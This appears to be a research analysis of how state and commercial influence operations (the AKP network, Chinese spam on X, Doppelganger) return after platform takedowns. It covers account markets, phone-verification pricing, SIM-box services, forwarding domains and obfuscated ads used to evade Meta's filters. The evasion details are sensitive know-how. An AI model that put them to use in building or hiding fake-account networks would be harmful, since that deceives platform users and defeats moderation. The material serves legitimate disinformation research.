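*Information Operations in Turkey* is a rare attempt to find a network's successors from outside the platform. In June 2020 Twitter released data on 7,340 accounts it had removed and attributed to the AKP. To see whether the operation had continued, the researchers picked 13 live accounts that often interacted with the removed ones and posted very similar material. They collected all the accounts that followed these 13 or were followed by them, left out President Erdoğan and the accounts he followed, and kept only accounts created in 2020. This gave them 7,973 accounts and 9.3 million tweets.

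Some of the evidence for a handover is direct. The owners of 47 live accounts stated in their profiles that they were replacing a suspended account, and another 112 accounts were labelled as backups. In January 2020, accounts that Twitter would later list as removed interacted 530 times with the newly created ones, mostly by retweeting them or including them in follow trains. Nearly all of the removed accounts still active that month then stopped posting.

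This was five months before Twitter announced the takedown, and Twitter had suspended other accounts on the list in 2018 and 2019. The June 2020 announcement therefore covered about two years of suspensions, so the operators had plenty of time to create new accounts and use the surviving ones to promote them.

The researchers also looked for direct replacements by comparing usernames. They accepted a pair if the usernames were almost identical, or if the usernames were fairly similar and the accounts also shared a display name, profile text or some contacts. They found 169 pairs, equal to about 2% of the live accounts. The same method found 151 pairs between two sets of Chinese accounts that Twitter had released eight months apart, but only three between two Russian sets. The researchers did not estimate how many pairs would match by chance, which could matter with thousands of names. The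 Russian result is weak evidence that operators stayed away, since the second Russian set had only 416 accounts and came out three months after the first.

Most accounts gave no such clues, so the researchers trained a classifier, built on a Turkish language model, to tell the removed accounts' tweets from those of ordinary users. They trained it on data from 3,569 removed accounts and a similar number of Turkish-language accounts found by searching for common words. They then tested it on the collected accounts that had tweeted at least once and that Twitter had suspended by December 2021.

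| Accounts | Number tested | Classed as linked to the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Collected accounts that Twitter later suspended | 2,093 | 1,648 (79%) |
| Collected accounts that Twitter had not suspended | 5,409 | 4,181 (77%) |
| Ordinary Turkish-language accounts | 3,000 | about 900 (30%) |

The last figure follows from the researchers' published error rates. The classifier flagged the collected accounts far more often than ordinary ones, so many of them did write like the removed network. But it flagged suspended and unsuspended accounts at almost the same rate. Most of the unsuspended accounts may also have belonged to the operation and been missed by Twitter. Or the classifier may have been detecting enthusiasm for the AKP, which operators and sincere supporters share. Comparison with the ordinary accounts can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not select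 those accounts for their politics.

Further training on accounts that Twitter had suspended by February 2021 made the classifier more precise. In a new test, 87% of the accounts it flagged were ones Twitter suspended later, compared with 65% in the original test. The other accounts in the new test were again ordinary users, so the problem remained.

The researchers acknowledged that they had not studied how many of their 7,973 accounts belonged to ordinary AKP supporters, and they did not claim that every account was part of the operation. A different choice of 13 starting accounts would have produced a different set. They also left out accounts created before 2020, so they missed any backups that the operators had prepared earlier. A suspension does little to show that an account belonged to the operation, because Twitter also suspends accounts that are abusive or have been hacked.

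The researchers also tested whether the network depended on accounts that openly declared a role, such as backups and members of retweeting groups. They deleted all 915 from a map of 11,551 removed and live accounts. The average distance between two accounts rose only from 3.5 steps to 3.6. They concluded that less conspicuous accounts held the network together and helped it survive takedowns. They may be right, but the deleted accounts were only 8% of the total, and most large, well-connected networks would survive a loss of that size.

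The study shows that some people returned after suspension and that existing accounts helped new ones gain attention. The number who returned on behalf of the AKP is unknown and could be anywhere from a few hundred to several thousand.

### What a 97% suspension rate means

A much larger study shows that a platform can suspend nearly every account of a certain kind without stopping the activity. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano et al., 2026) examined posts that X had labelled as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. Many came from accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese. The researchers identified these accounts by the near-absence of kana, the phonetic characters used in Japanese but not in Chinese.

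They then searched for repeated text. A text counted as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. An account counted as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. These criteria identified 734,173 accounts with about 495 million posts.

Most of this activity was commercial spam. Offers of easy money made up 22.6% of the posts, and political claims only 0.038%, or roughly 190,000 posts. The study did not identify the people behind the accounts, so it cannot show that the same operators came back after a suspension. It does record what happened to a very large number of cheap, repetitive accounts on one platform.

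When the researchers checked, X had suspended 710,595 of the coordinated accounts (96.79%), compared with 22.0% of a random sample of 57,200 Chinese-language accounts that did not meet their definition. The gap suggests that X and the researchers were identifying much the same behaviour. The researchers note that it does not measure their method's accuracy, since X does not publish its reasons for suspending an account.

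Yet the activity continued throughout the 23 months. On 25 May 2025 the coordinated accounts went from about 85,000 posts a day to 953,000, and posting kept rising until July. In June they produced 22.75% of all posts in the Japanese-labelled stream, up from 5.56% in April. The most common messages changed from month to month but remained the same kind of money offer, as one would expect if an operation were regularly replacing its texts.

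These facts are compatible because the 96.79% includes every account suspended by the date of the check, however long the suspension took. It therefore can't be used on its own to work out the daily removal rate in the earlier model of replacement and removal. A platform that removed only 1% of live accounts each day would remove about 97% of any batch within a year, but the average account would last 100 days.

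Replacement was fast. The 734,173 accounts created over the period average about 1,050 a day, or roughly one every 80 seconds. But the median gap between one new account and the next was only 8.9 seconds, so whoever created them worked in bursts. The true number was probably higher, because the count leaves out accounts with fewer than 13 posts, including any that X suspended almost immediately.

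Account lifetimes are more informative than the suspension rate. Half of the coordinated accounts made their first and last posts within about 1.8 days of each other, while the median for other Chinese-language accounts was about ten months. If suspensions caused this, X was acting quickly. But the researchers did not have suspension dates, and some operators may have abandoned accounts before X acted. An earlier Russian operation, Secondary Infektion, typically used an account for a single article and then abandoned it, sometimes within minutes of creating it. The operator lost nothing if such an account was later suspended.

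The coordinated accounts also posted heavily despite their short lives, averaging about 670 posts each. Their short lives do seem to have limited their audience, though. Among posts that drew at least 1,000 reactions, most reactions came from other coordinated accounts. Posts with explicit sexual vocabulary reached a wider audience, with around 40% of reactions coming from outside the Chinese-language population. Accounts that last two days would be a problem for an operator who needs loyal followers, but they may be enough for a spammer who needs a few people to click on an offer.

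X had suspended every account that posted mainly political claims, the highest rate of any group. However, the method detects only repeated wording, so it would miss an operation that used AI to write every post differently. It would also miss one that wrote mainly in Japanese. The 100% rate therefore applies only to political accounts that repeated their wording.

### News Front, Endless Mayfly and a network aimed at Tibetans

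Facebook first removed News Front, a pro-Russian outlet based in Crimea, in April 2020. In early 2021 ISD and other researchers found it active there again, using disguised links and copies of its website at new addresses to get around Facebook's blocks. Facebook removed the accounts and blocked the addresses, but the operators were back months later. Thomas found no notable change in their methods, and some of the new addresses were almost identical to ones Facebook had already blocked.

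After removing a network, Facebook often added data about it to an automated tool meant to block attempts to return, according to CyberScoop's *The worst part about finding Facebook disinformation is finding it again*. Thomas argued that if researchers working by hand could find News Front again, Facebook was probably relying too much on automation. That is a fair criticism of this case, but outsiders rarely see the attempts that Facebook blocks unless the company reports them. Rosen (2023) gives an example in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*. Within 24 hours of launching its social network Threads, Meta blocked accounts linked to a previously removed operation that were trying to establish themselves there.

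Endless Mayfly, the Iranian operation that Meta first removed in 2018, has a history spanning 2013 to 2024. Its operators repeatedly rebuilt on Meta's platforms before abandoning them, so it is an example of both regrowth and displacement.

Another network with Iranian links returned years after its removal. In 2023 Meta removed 50 assets that were run from Turkey and Iran and supported false news sites in Turkish, and it connected them to a network it had taken down in 2018. Meta did not name the earlier network, so it is unclear whether it was part of Endless Mayfly. The Pages removed in 2023 had about 11,000 followers and the Instagram accounts about 17,000, although Meta said it had acted before the operators could build an audience.

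Meta found a smaller Chinese network in late 2024 by looking specifically for removed networks that were trying to return, and linked it to one it had reported in the third quarter of 2023. The operators posed mostly as Tibetans living abroad and criticised the Dalai Lama, mainly by sharing posts from real people. Meta removed 18 Facebook accounts, two Pages, four Groups and five Instagram accounts. Its automated systems had disabled many of the fake accounts before the investigation began.

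The predecessor was probably a network of 13 Facebook accounts and seven Groups described in Meta's *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023), since the report's large Chinese network, which had 4,789 accounts, posed as Americans. If so, the operators had rebuilt to about the same size in roughly a year, but their Groups had only about 120 members, compared with 1,400 before. Their new Pages had about 2,400 followers, but Meta judged that the network had not yet built an audience in any genuine community.

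## The market for replacement accounts

An operator who has lost a network can buy replacement accounts in bulk, at a price that depends on whether the operation needs new or established ones. Verifying a new account by phone costs about ten US cents on several of the largest platforms, while an established account with followers can cost hundreds of dollars.

### How an account reaches an operator

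*Victim as a Service* (2025) describes AI personas that researchers built to engage with scammers. Each persona needed social media accounts, so the researchers needed much the same supplies as an influence operator. They routed each persona's traffic through a separate home internet connection, created an email address, and paid a service for a phone number that could receive the platform's verification code. They added a short biography and an AI-generated selfie, then saved the login data so that software could run the account.

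The phone numbers come from companies that keep thousands of SIM cards in racks of devices or use virtual numbers meant for businesses. Some come from hacked phones, as Trend Micro's *SMS PVA Services' Use of Infected Android Phones* reported. The customer pays for one verification on one platform, and the seller can offer the same number for other platforms.

Operators can give each account its own internet address by using residential proxy networks, which sell access to household connections, many of them hijacked. In January 2026 Google acted against IPIDEA, one of the largest such networks, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). But Google also said that the industry "appears to be rapidly expanding" (Fisher, 2026, *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network*). Google later acted against another network, NetNut, and estimated that it had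 cut the network operator's pool by millions of devices. It added that individual networks had appeared resilient after the IPIDEA action.

A finished account can be used immediately or stored. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) points out that buyers can evade account-age checks by choosing an account that is years old and has a believable history. A sudden change in what the account posts may still expose it, such as a switch from six years of hobby posts to six weeks of coordinated political messages. The researchers suggested checking for such changes but did not test the method.

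Accounts with an audience cost much more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) collected 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 on X, $298 on Instagram, $755 on TikTok and $759 on YouTube. Buyers may get fewer followers than advertised. TikTok sellers who advertised a follower count claimed a median of 20,807, but the TikTok accounts that the researchers could look up had a median of one follower. The two groups of accounts were not identical, so the gap does not prove that sellers lied.

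### The Cambridge price index

The best price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), whose creators used it in the *Science* paper *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). According to COTSI's *Methodology*, they identified 17 vendors of phone verification, ranked them by web traffic, and looked among the largest for those that openly published both prices and stock. A script collects these figures for each combination of platform and country. The index then averages the prices, giving more weight to offers with more verifications in stock.

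The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for verifying an account in the year to July 2025, based on four vendors at a time. One verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification.

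Prices also differ by platform. The worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

A low list price does not guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one large provider and over 90% of the time with numbers from another. They attributed much of the difference to the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

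The researchers also examined account prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link with elections for Facebook or Instagram. They attribute this difference to the visible phone numbers on Telegram and WhatsApp accounts, which mean an operator needs local numbers to look convincing. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

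That explanation fits the pattern, but the index does not record who bought the verifications, and scammers or marketing firms might also be busier before elections. The 15% increase in the WhatsApp price adds only about $150 to the cost of 1,000 accounts. The index may also miss some of the most important buyers. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, says state-level operators often use their own closed infrastructure, although he suspects they outsource some work to smaller vendors.

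### The SIM-box raid of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia raided a service that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. They worked with Europol, the European Union's police agency, and with Austrian and Estonian investigators. The Latvian State Police's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru* (2025) lists 40,000 seized SIM cards and 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold many cards. Police also took over the service's servers and two of its websites.

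Customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts, according to a Europol statement in Finance Magnates' *Cybercrime-as-a-Service Network Taken Down in Europe*. The Latvian police estimated about 50 million and said the phone numbers worked on more than 160 online services. If each seized card had verified one account on each of 160 services, the total would be 6.4 million. The business must therefore have used many more cards than the police found, or reused numbers on the same service.

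The known victims lost money to fraud. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) mentions fake sales and WhatsApp scams with over 3,000 victims, but no political campaigns. An influence operator could have rented the same phone numbers, but the authorities have not said that any did.

There is little evidence of how the raid affected supply. On 23 December, ten weeks after the raid, verification with a Malaysian number cost $0.40 on average, with Facebook at $0.18 and X at $0.05. These index prices come from a Malaysiakini article reposted by the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2025). Verification was still cheap in this one country, but without earlier Malaysian figures, it is unclear whether the raid raised prices there.

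Six days after that, SMS-Activate shut down. According to The Jerusalem Post, it was one of the four vendors whose prices the Cambridge study used. Twoline's *What Happened to SMS-Activate* (2026) attributes the closure to some combination of payment, supply and regulatory pressures, but does not establish a cause. Davis's *SMS Activate Alternatives* recommended ten other suppliers. Both articles are promotional, so they are weak evidence for anything beyond the closure.

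Russia's ban on registering accounts on behalf of others had a clearer effect, and vendors had suspended verification with Russian phone numbers by September 2025. But vendors based in Russia could still sell numbers from other countries, which are usually enough for an operator on Facebook.

### The accounts stored in Pakistan

Operators can avoid some of these suppliers if someone has already stockpiled accounts. The roughly 575,000 accounts from Pakistan that Meta removed in 2026 seem to have been such a stockpile. Someone had used a script to create them in bursts, and Meta thinks they were stored so that they would look older and more legitimate.

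Dormant accounts are difficult to find because they show almost none of the behaviour that detection systems look for. These accounts were found through their names and signals at registration. The script that generated the names had apparently combined Hindi characters without regard for the language, and some names were unpronounceable. A producer with a list of real names could have avoided that mistake.

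Meta believes one group probably made the accounts for others to use, though it could not rule out that a single operator made and used them. It removed them under its rules on fraud and scams and did not connect them to any influence operation. They still matter to regrowth because an influence operator could buy similar accounts. Phone verification for all 575,000 accounts would have cost about $46,000 at the index's average price for Meta, if the producer had paid for each verification separately. The producer also lost the time spent ageing the accounts, which it could not quickly make up by spending more money.

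### What survives of purchased engagement

An operator can also buy likes, comments and followers to make new accounts look popular. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has been buying such engagement since 2019 to see how much of it the platforms remove. For its latest report, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the centre used 28 fake accounts to publish 126 non-political posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025. It bought engagement from ten providers and traced it to 30,011 fake accounts.

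| Platform | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement still online after four weeks | Price of a ready-made account, in euro cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 71.5 |
| X | 82% | 43% | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 6.7 |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | 11.6 |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 8.6 |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 0.8 |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) | 7.2 |

The average removal rate was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. This is a simple average of the seven platforms, so the Russian network VKontakte counts as much as Facebook. Without VKontakte and Bluesky, which was new to the experiment, the average is about 40%, still a large improvement.

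If X removed a constant share of the remaining accounts each day, 82% in five weeks means just under 5% a day, and an average account would last about three weeks. At TikTok's pace, it would last more than two years. These figures are rough because a platform may remove many accounts at once.

Removing an account does not necessarily remove the engagement it produced. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts, but all of the engagement remained. About 76.5% of the engagement arrived within three days, compared with 96% in 2024, which is slower but still quick enough for an operator trying to make a new account look established.

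Most of the removed accounts belonged to the providers, who use them for many customers. Losing them may raise a provider's costs without any direct expense to the influence operator. The researchers' own posting accounts were more like those an operator would run. About two months into the experiment, Bluesky had removed all of them, and X had removed two of the four on its platform.

### Are accounts too cheap to limit regrowth?

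Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, called the costs of fake accounts "absolutely trivial". The figures for replacing 1,000 accounts mostly support this.

| What the operator buys | Price each | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification at the average price for Meta | $0.08 | $80 |
| Phone verification at the average price in Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Established X accounts at the median asking price | $17 | $17,000 |
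| Established Instagram accounts at the median asking price | $298 | $298,000 |

If only 21% of attempts worked and the vendor charged for every failure, the $80 cost would rise to about $380. An organisation with paid staff could easily afford either amount. The International Burke Institute's network spent about $6,400 on adverts. At average prices, verifying the 15 Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta removed would have cost less than $2.

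Even these prices may be too high, because one phone number can often verify several accounts on the same platform. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difference using prices from 2013 and 2014, when a code for one Google account cost 14 cents and a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents. If a card verifies five accounts, the number costs between 3 and 8 cents per account. After other small costs are added, charging each account for its own number overstates the total by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. With recent Cambridge prices for the codes, the range is 1.2 to 4.3.

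Sharing might help explain why ready-made Instagram accounts cost under one euro cent in the NATO study even though a single verification averaged ten US cents. Sellers may also have used numbers from cheaper countries or registered without a phone.

Platforms can influence these prices. When sellers began using free internet phone numbers, the price of verified Google accounts fell by 30–40%, and it recovered after Google penalised registrations from the providers most often abused. Maleki and colleagues calculate that a limit of three accounts per number would remove the benefit of sharing a 42-cent SIM card, without raising the price for someone who needs one account. But an operator would then pay about 15 cents per account instead of 9, or only about $56 more for 1,000 accounts.

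Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that higher account prices partly reflect stronger efforts by platforms to block fake registrations. VKontakte fits this explanation, with the highest price and the highest removal rate. But X removed 82% of the accounts even though new ones cost 1.3 cents, so a platform can apparently remove fake accounts quickly without making them expensive to replace.

The argument that supply matters is stronger for accounts that work and last. In the NATO experiment, an automated system could create accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended its accounts immediately. Operators also face much higher prices if they need a local WhatsApp number or an account with a real following, though many need neither. Spamouflage's operators could easily replace its crude accounts, but they could not simply buy back He Jingrun's contacts.

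Account supply therefore does little to limit how many accounts return, though it can limit how useful they are. Verification costs begin to matter when platforms remove accounts very quickly. In the earlier invented example, faster removal meant that the operation needed 5,000 new accounts a day instead of 50 to regain its audience. At ten cents each, the cost would rise from $5 to $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year. That could stop a small group, whether people or AI agents ran its accounts, but probably not a government.

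## Doppelganger: replacing blocked websites and adverts

Operators can keep replacing cheap accounts for as long as someone pays. The Russian operation Doppelganger has been replacing accounts, web addresses and adverts since 2022. Its main aim has been to weaken support for Ukraine. It is the best-documented case of continuous removal and replacement because Meta and several governments have published so much about it, and thousands of internal files leaked in 2024 from one of the companies behind it.

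### Copied news sites and throwaway adverts

Doppelganger is named after its copies of real news sites, including Le Monde, The Guardian, Der Spiegel and Fox News. *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), a running archive of the case kept by the research organisation EU DisinfoLab, describes how the operators registered web addresses that looked like the real ones but had endings such as .ltd or .online. They also copied government sites and used them to announce invented measures, such as a tax to support Ukraine. The operators ran their own outlets too, the largest of which, Reliable Recent News (RRN), stored much of the operation's material.

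A copied site has no regular readers, so the operators had to bring people in from social media. They bought Facebook adverts through thousands of Pages, often abandoning a Page after one advert. Fake profiles also posted links in the comments under established Pages. The profiles in one group were all named Odette and supposedly worked for Netflix.

The adverts usually linked to a throwaway address that forwarded readers to the copied site, sometimes through several more addresses. Some of the sites opened only for readers in the target country. Meta's *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) traces one advert that offered Germans cheap recipes. Readers in Germany who clicked were sent to a copy of Cosmopolitan's website, where an article blamed the war in Ukraine for high food prices. Everyone else saw a page of nonsense, so a reviewer in another country would have found nothing political.

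Forwarding addresses made Meta's blocks easier for the operators to get around. When Meta blocked one, they could buy another and leave the copied site where it was. By August 2024, Meta had blocked over 6,000 of the operation's domains. According to EU DisinfoLab, 96% of the technical indicators Meta had published by then were forwarding addresses.

In December 2022 Meta attributed the operation to two Russian companies, Structura National Technology and the Social Design Agency (SDA). The US Treasury says both companies worked at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. The US Justice Department also connected ANO Dialog to the operation's early infrastructure, and Meta found links to people at MGIMO, a Moscow university that trains diplomats. Doppelganger is therefore better understood as a programme with several contractors than as a single team, and a takedown that stops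 one contractor may not interrupt the others.

### Blocks, sanctions and seizures

Meta first removed the network in September 2022, after it had spent about $105,000 on adverts. Within a year the operators had added the United States and Israel to their original targets of France, Germany and Ukraine. The Record's *Russians impersonate Washington Post and Fox News with anti-Ukraine stories* describes the copies of news sites they made for American readers. By then Meta had blocked thousands of their domains, and Rosen called Doppelganger the largest and most persistent Russian operation the company had removed since 2017.

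The European Union sanctioned both companies on 28 July 2023, freezing their assets and barring EU citizens and companies from making funds available to them. Such sanctions don't remove accounts or websites. SDA also bought its adverts under false names, and Meta relied on advertisers to declare who was paying. Some adverts listed the beneficiary as "0" or "Fake".

*Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) estimated that SDA paid Meta about $331,000 for adverts in France, Germany, Italy and Poland after the EU sanctions. Its figures work out at about $26,000 a month in the last quarter of 2023 and $32,000 a month between April and July 2024. The paper applied 2022 prices to every advert, so the rise reflects adverts reaching more accounts.

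The US Treasury imposed its own sanctions on 20 March 2024, and the adverts continued. The same researchers matched 76 cartoons in SDA's leaked files to 360 adverts on Facebook. Cartoons that SDA's artists drew on 2 April 2024 appeared the next day in two adverts, which reached 11,295 and 9,202 French accounts.

Victims of the copying could also claim the fake web addresses one at a time. In October 2023 the French government won control of an address that imitated its foreign ministry's, after a ruling by the World Intellectual Property Organization. Other owners have since won similar cases.

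The largest action against the websites came on 4 September 2024, two months before the presidential election, when the US Justice Department seized more than thirty domains. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacements, all created within a day. They had the same names as the seized sites but different domain endings, and the operators had registered some seconds apart. Eleven used Namecheap, the company that had sold the false French ministry address. The new sites also had the same Google Analytics account numbers as the old ones, so the same people almost certainly built them.

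The operators had evidently kept copies of their content. Most of the new sites already had articles from the first half of 2023, and RRN's went back to March 2022. A month after the seizures, the sites were publishing at about the same rate as before. RRN alone listed over 31,000 articles, although this counts each translation separately and the site published in at least nine languages.

The seizures achieved almost nothing if judged by how quickly the operators returned, but DFRLab counted articles and did not measure readership. It found no evidence that the articles were spreading widely on social media, and X had suspended many of the accounts associated with the sites. The operation may have lost few readers to the seizures because it already had few. The operators may have abandoned the rest of the seized domains, or DFRLab may not have found their replacements.

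Hosting companies offered another possible way to disrupt the campaign. Meta's *Q3 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) describes how the operators moved disrupted sites to new hosts, sometimes in less than 24 hours. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, which had hosted part of the campaign and specialised in customers that other hosts would remove. A year later Meta still described the copied websites as a "constantly regenerating infrastructure".

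### Links dropped on Facebook but kept on X

Meta's blocks changed how the operators worked. In April 2024 they stopped trying to share links on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta. They soon started again at a much lower rate, and Meta removed over 5,000 of their accounts and Pages between May and August. In October and November they tried advertising posts they had placed on Reddit, Pinterest, Tumblr and Medium, large services that Meta could hardly block outright. After that, their adverts were pictures with a few words and no links, which Meta calls "memes to nowhere".

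The operators also disguised or broke up words in the adverts to get past automated filters, until some of the text was barely legible. Just before the US election, they repeatedly submitted adverts involving croissants, apparently to find out whether the words or the pictures were triggering Meta's blocks.

In mid-November 2024 the operators stopped targeting the United States, Ukraine and Poland on Meta's services and concentrated on Germany, France and Israel. The end of the US election campaign might explain why they dropped the United States, but not why they dropped Ukraine and Poland. Meta noted that the operators did not seem to have made the same change on other platforms.

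Meta credits its own enforcement for the loss of the links, and there is good reason to believe it, because the operators kept sharing links elsewhere after they stopped on Facebook. New orders from Moscow or a change in the war would probably have affected every service. Doppelganger is therefore one of the few cases with a rough comparison group, although the operators may have moved some of their effort from Facebook to X.

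In *Fool Me Once*, Terroille, Lesser and colleagues (2024) studied the operation on X in June 2024. They found 1,366 accounts that had each published one post between 4 and 28 June. The posts were in six languages, and many other accounts then spread them in replies to unrelated users. By the end of the month, the posts had over 4.66 million views by X's count, or about 3,400 each. A few replies seemed to come from real people, so the researchers suggested a rating of 2 on the Breakout Scale.

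The researchers reported the activity to X on 15 July, when 623 of the 1,236 posts they had collected were still online. The other posts had already disappeared, so X may have been removing some on its own initiative, but the complaint made almost no difference. By 23 August, X had suspended only one of the 623 accounts behind the remaining posts. The researchers also found 98 pro-Russian adverts on Facebook from the same month, but they had no need to report these to Meta because the Pages that ran them were already down or no longer in use.

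The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Some of the Facebook Pages may have been out of use because the operators had finished with them. On X, the operators lost little when an account was suspended weeks after its only post. X would have had to act within hours to reduce their audience.

### How many people saw the adverts

Meta says it stops most of the adverts early, but outside researchers have found that millions of accounts saw them. Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin (2024) measured the adverts' reach in *No Embargo In Sight*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics. *Influence by Design*, by AI Forensics and the investigators CheckFirst and Reset Tech, estimated how many people clicked. Bavaria's intelligence service published data on clicks recorded on two of the operation's servers.

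| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, August 2024 | Mid-2024 | Attempts to run adverts | Most caught before running or within hours |
| Meta, February 2025 | Late 2024 | Attempts to obtain accounts or run adverts | Vast majority blocked quickly, "typically before anyone sees them" |
| *No Embargo In Sight* | August 2023 to March 2024 | Combined reach of 3,826 adverts in France and Germany | Over 38 million accounts, counting repeats |
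| *Influence by Design* | August 2023 to October 2024 | Estimated clicks on adverts in four EU countries | 123,000 or 192,000 |
| Bavarian intelligence | May 2023 to July 2024 | Recorded clicks on two servers, all countries | 828,842 |

The AI Forensics researchers searched Meta's public advert library for texts that were copies, translations or rewordings of one another. They then added up the number of accounts each advert had reached. Someone who saw ten adverts counts ten times, so the total of 38 million is not the number of different people reached. The average was about 9,900 accounts per advert.

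This finding can be true even if Meta blocked nearly all the adverts. The library records only adverts that ran, whereas Meta's claim is about the share of all attempts that it blocked. If Meta had blocked 19 out of every 20 adverts, the 3,826 that ran would imply about 76,500 attempts in seven and a half months, and would still have produced the whole 38 million. Meta gives that share but not the total number of attempts, so outsiders cannot check its claim.

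Stopping an advert within hours can also be too late to keep it from reaching many people. Meta had moderated less than 20% of the adverts in the AI Forensics study. Among those mentioning Israel, it moderated 23% in France and 37% in Germany, but the moderated adverts had already reached about 386,000 accounts in France and 142,000 in Germany. In France, that is about 7,600 accounts per moderated advert, compared with 10,200 per unmoderated advert. The German figures are about 2,600 and 5,100. If the adverts were otherwise similar, late moderation reduced an advert's audience by about a quarter in France and half in Germany.

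The dates explain more of the disagreement. The AI Forensics data end in March 2024, and Meta's stronger claim is about the end of that year. SDA's leaked minutes from June 2024 describe political advertising on Facebook in Germany as "100% disabled", with loopholes remaining in France, Italy and Poland. SDA's staff had little reason to exaggerate Meta's success among themselves, so the minutes are good evidence that the blocks had improved in at least one country. The improvement came soon after AI Forensics published its findings and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta, both in April. But the estimated reach for April to July was the highest of the whole period, so the change probably came late or was limited to Germany.

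The click estimates are less reliable. The leaked files include 480 screenshots from SDA's advertising accounts between May and July 2022. They show at least 15.2 million views and 74,000 clicks for about $48,000, or roughly 65 cents a click. On average, 0.57% of the accounts shown an advert clicked on it. *Influence by Design* used this rate to estimate clicks on adverts from 2023 and 2024 that contained links. Its summary gives a total of over 123,000 and its main text about 192,000, with no explanation for the difference. Many of the later adverts were hard to read, so the true click rate was probably lower. The researchers also had to assume that prices stayed the same, so their estimate cannot show whether Meta's enforcement made each view or click more expensive.

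The Bavarian figures are actual counts, but they probably include visits from every service where the operators posted links, and some of the visitors may have been investigators or automated programs. The counts average about 1,800 clicks a day across all the target countries, while the adverts in the AI Forensics study reached about 139,000 accounts a day in France and 37,000 in Germany. At least until spring 2024, the operation could show many people a slogan, but it persuaded very few of them to read an article.

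### What the contractors were paid for

An anonymous source gave the SDA files to the newspapers Süddeutsche Zeitung and Delfi Estonia. The files include cartoons, planning documents and minutes of meetings. They are very probably genuine, because their metadata is largely intact and some of the files were still publicly accessible on a Russian storage service when researchers examined them.

In September 2023, SDA's monitoring team was collecting foreign press coverage of Doppelganger and choosing the most significant mentions for a report on the agency's activities. The coverage also helped SDA learn what investigators had discovered about its methods.

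An undated memo measured the campaign's success by how much of fact-checkers' output dealt with it. The memo started from Meta's figures for misinformation on Facebook in the first half of 2023, which it put at more than 40 million posts in Europe, including 7.4 million in France. It then took one fact-checking organisation in each of France, Germany, Italy and Spain and calculated what share of its posts from January to September concerned SDA's material. It concluded that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany and recommended expanding it in Italy and Spain. By this measure, every article that debunked an SDA story counted as a success, even if hardly anyone except the fact-checker had seen the story.

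Finabel (2025), a European military cooperation organisation, attributes about 40,000 pieces of content and 33.9 million comments to SDA between January and April 2024, which would be about 280,000 comments a day. The figures come from a Lund University study of the leaked files, and SDA may have inflated them if they rest on its own reports.

Some of this output was unlikely to persuade anyone. Meta suggested that the illegible adverts might serve mainly to "check the box" that someone had tried. SDA's minutes from June 2024 are consistent with this. Staff noted that videos of cats were getting through and discussed how much politics they could add to the text.

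*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, the Lund study (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), concluded that others had overestimated the campaign's impact. It also found that countermeasures had not had the intended effect and that SDA had used them to strengthen its own position. The disinformation scholar Thomas Rid discussed the same files in a Lawfare episode that describes a feedback loop where belief in a huge threat helps create a significant one.

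If clients rewarded SDA for output and publicity, a takedown would do little to deter it. The operators would lose accounts that cost a few cents each, and they could include the takedown announcement in their next report. Such publicity may even have helped them ask for a larger budget, as Meta warned in May 2024.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. The files show what SDA chose to report, and a contract linking its pay to press coverage would be stronger evidence. SDA also tracked whether people responded. Its staff saved click rates for individual adverts, and Structura documents obtained by The Washington Post included weekly reports on engagement across several platforms. The operators also spent months looking for ways past Meta's filters. That would make little sense if they cared only about volume, since they could post as much as they liked on services that removed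 less.

Either way, the operators had reason to continue as long as their client wanted the work done. When investigators publish technical details, they help other companies block the operation, but headlines about a vast Kremlin campaign also help SDA advertise itself. Reporting the small number of clicks along with the large number of posts would reduce that benefit to SDA.

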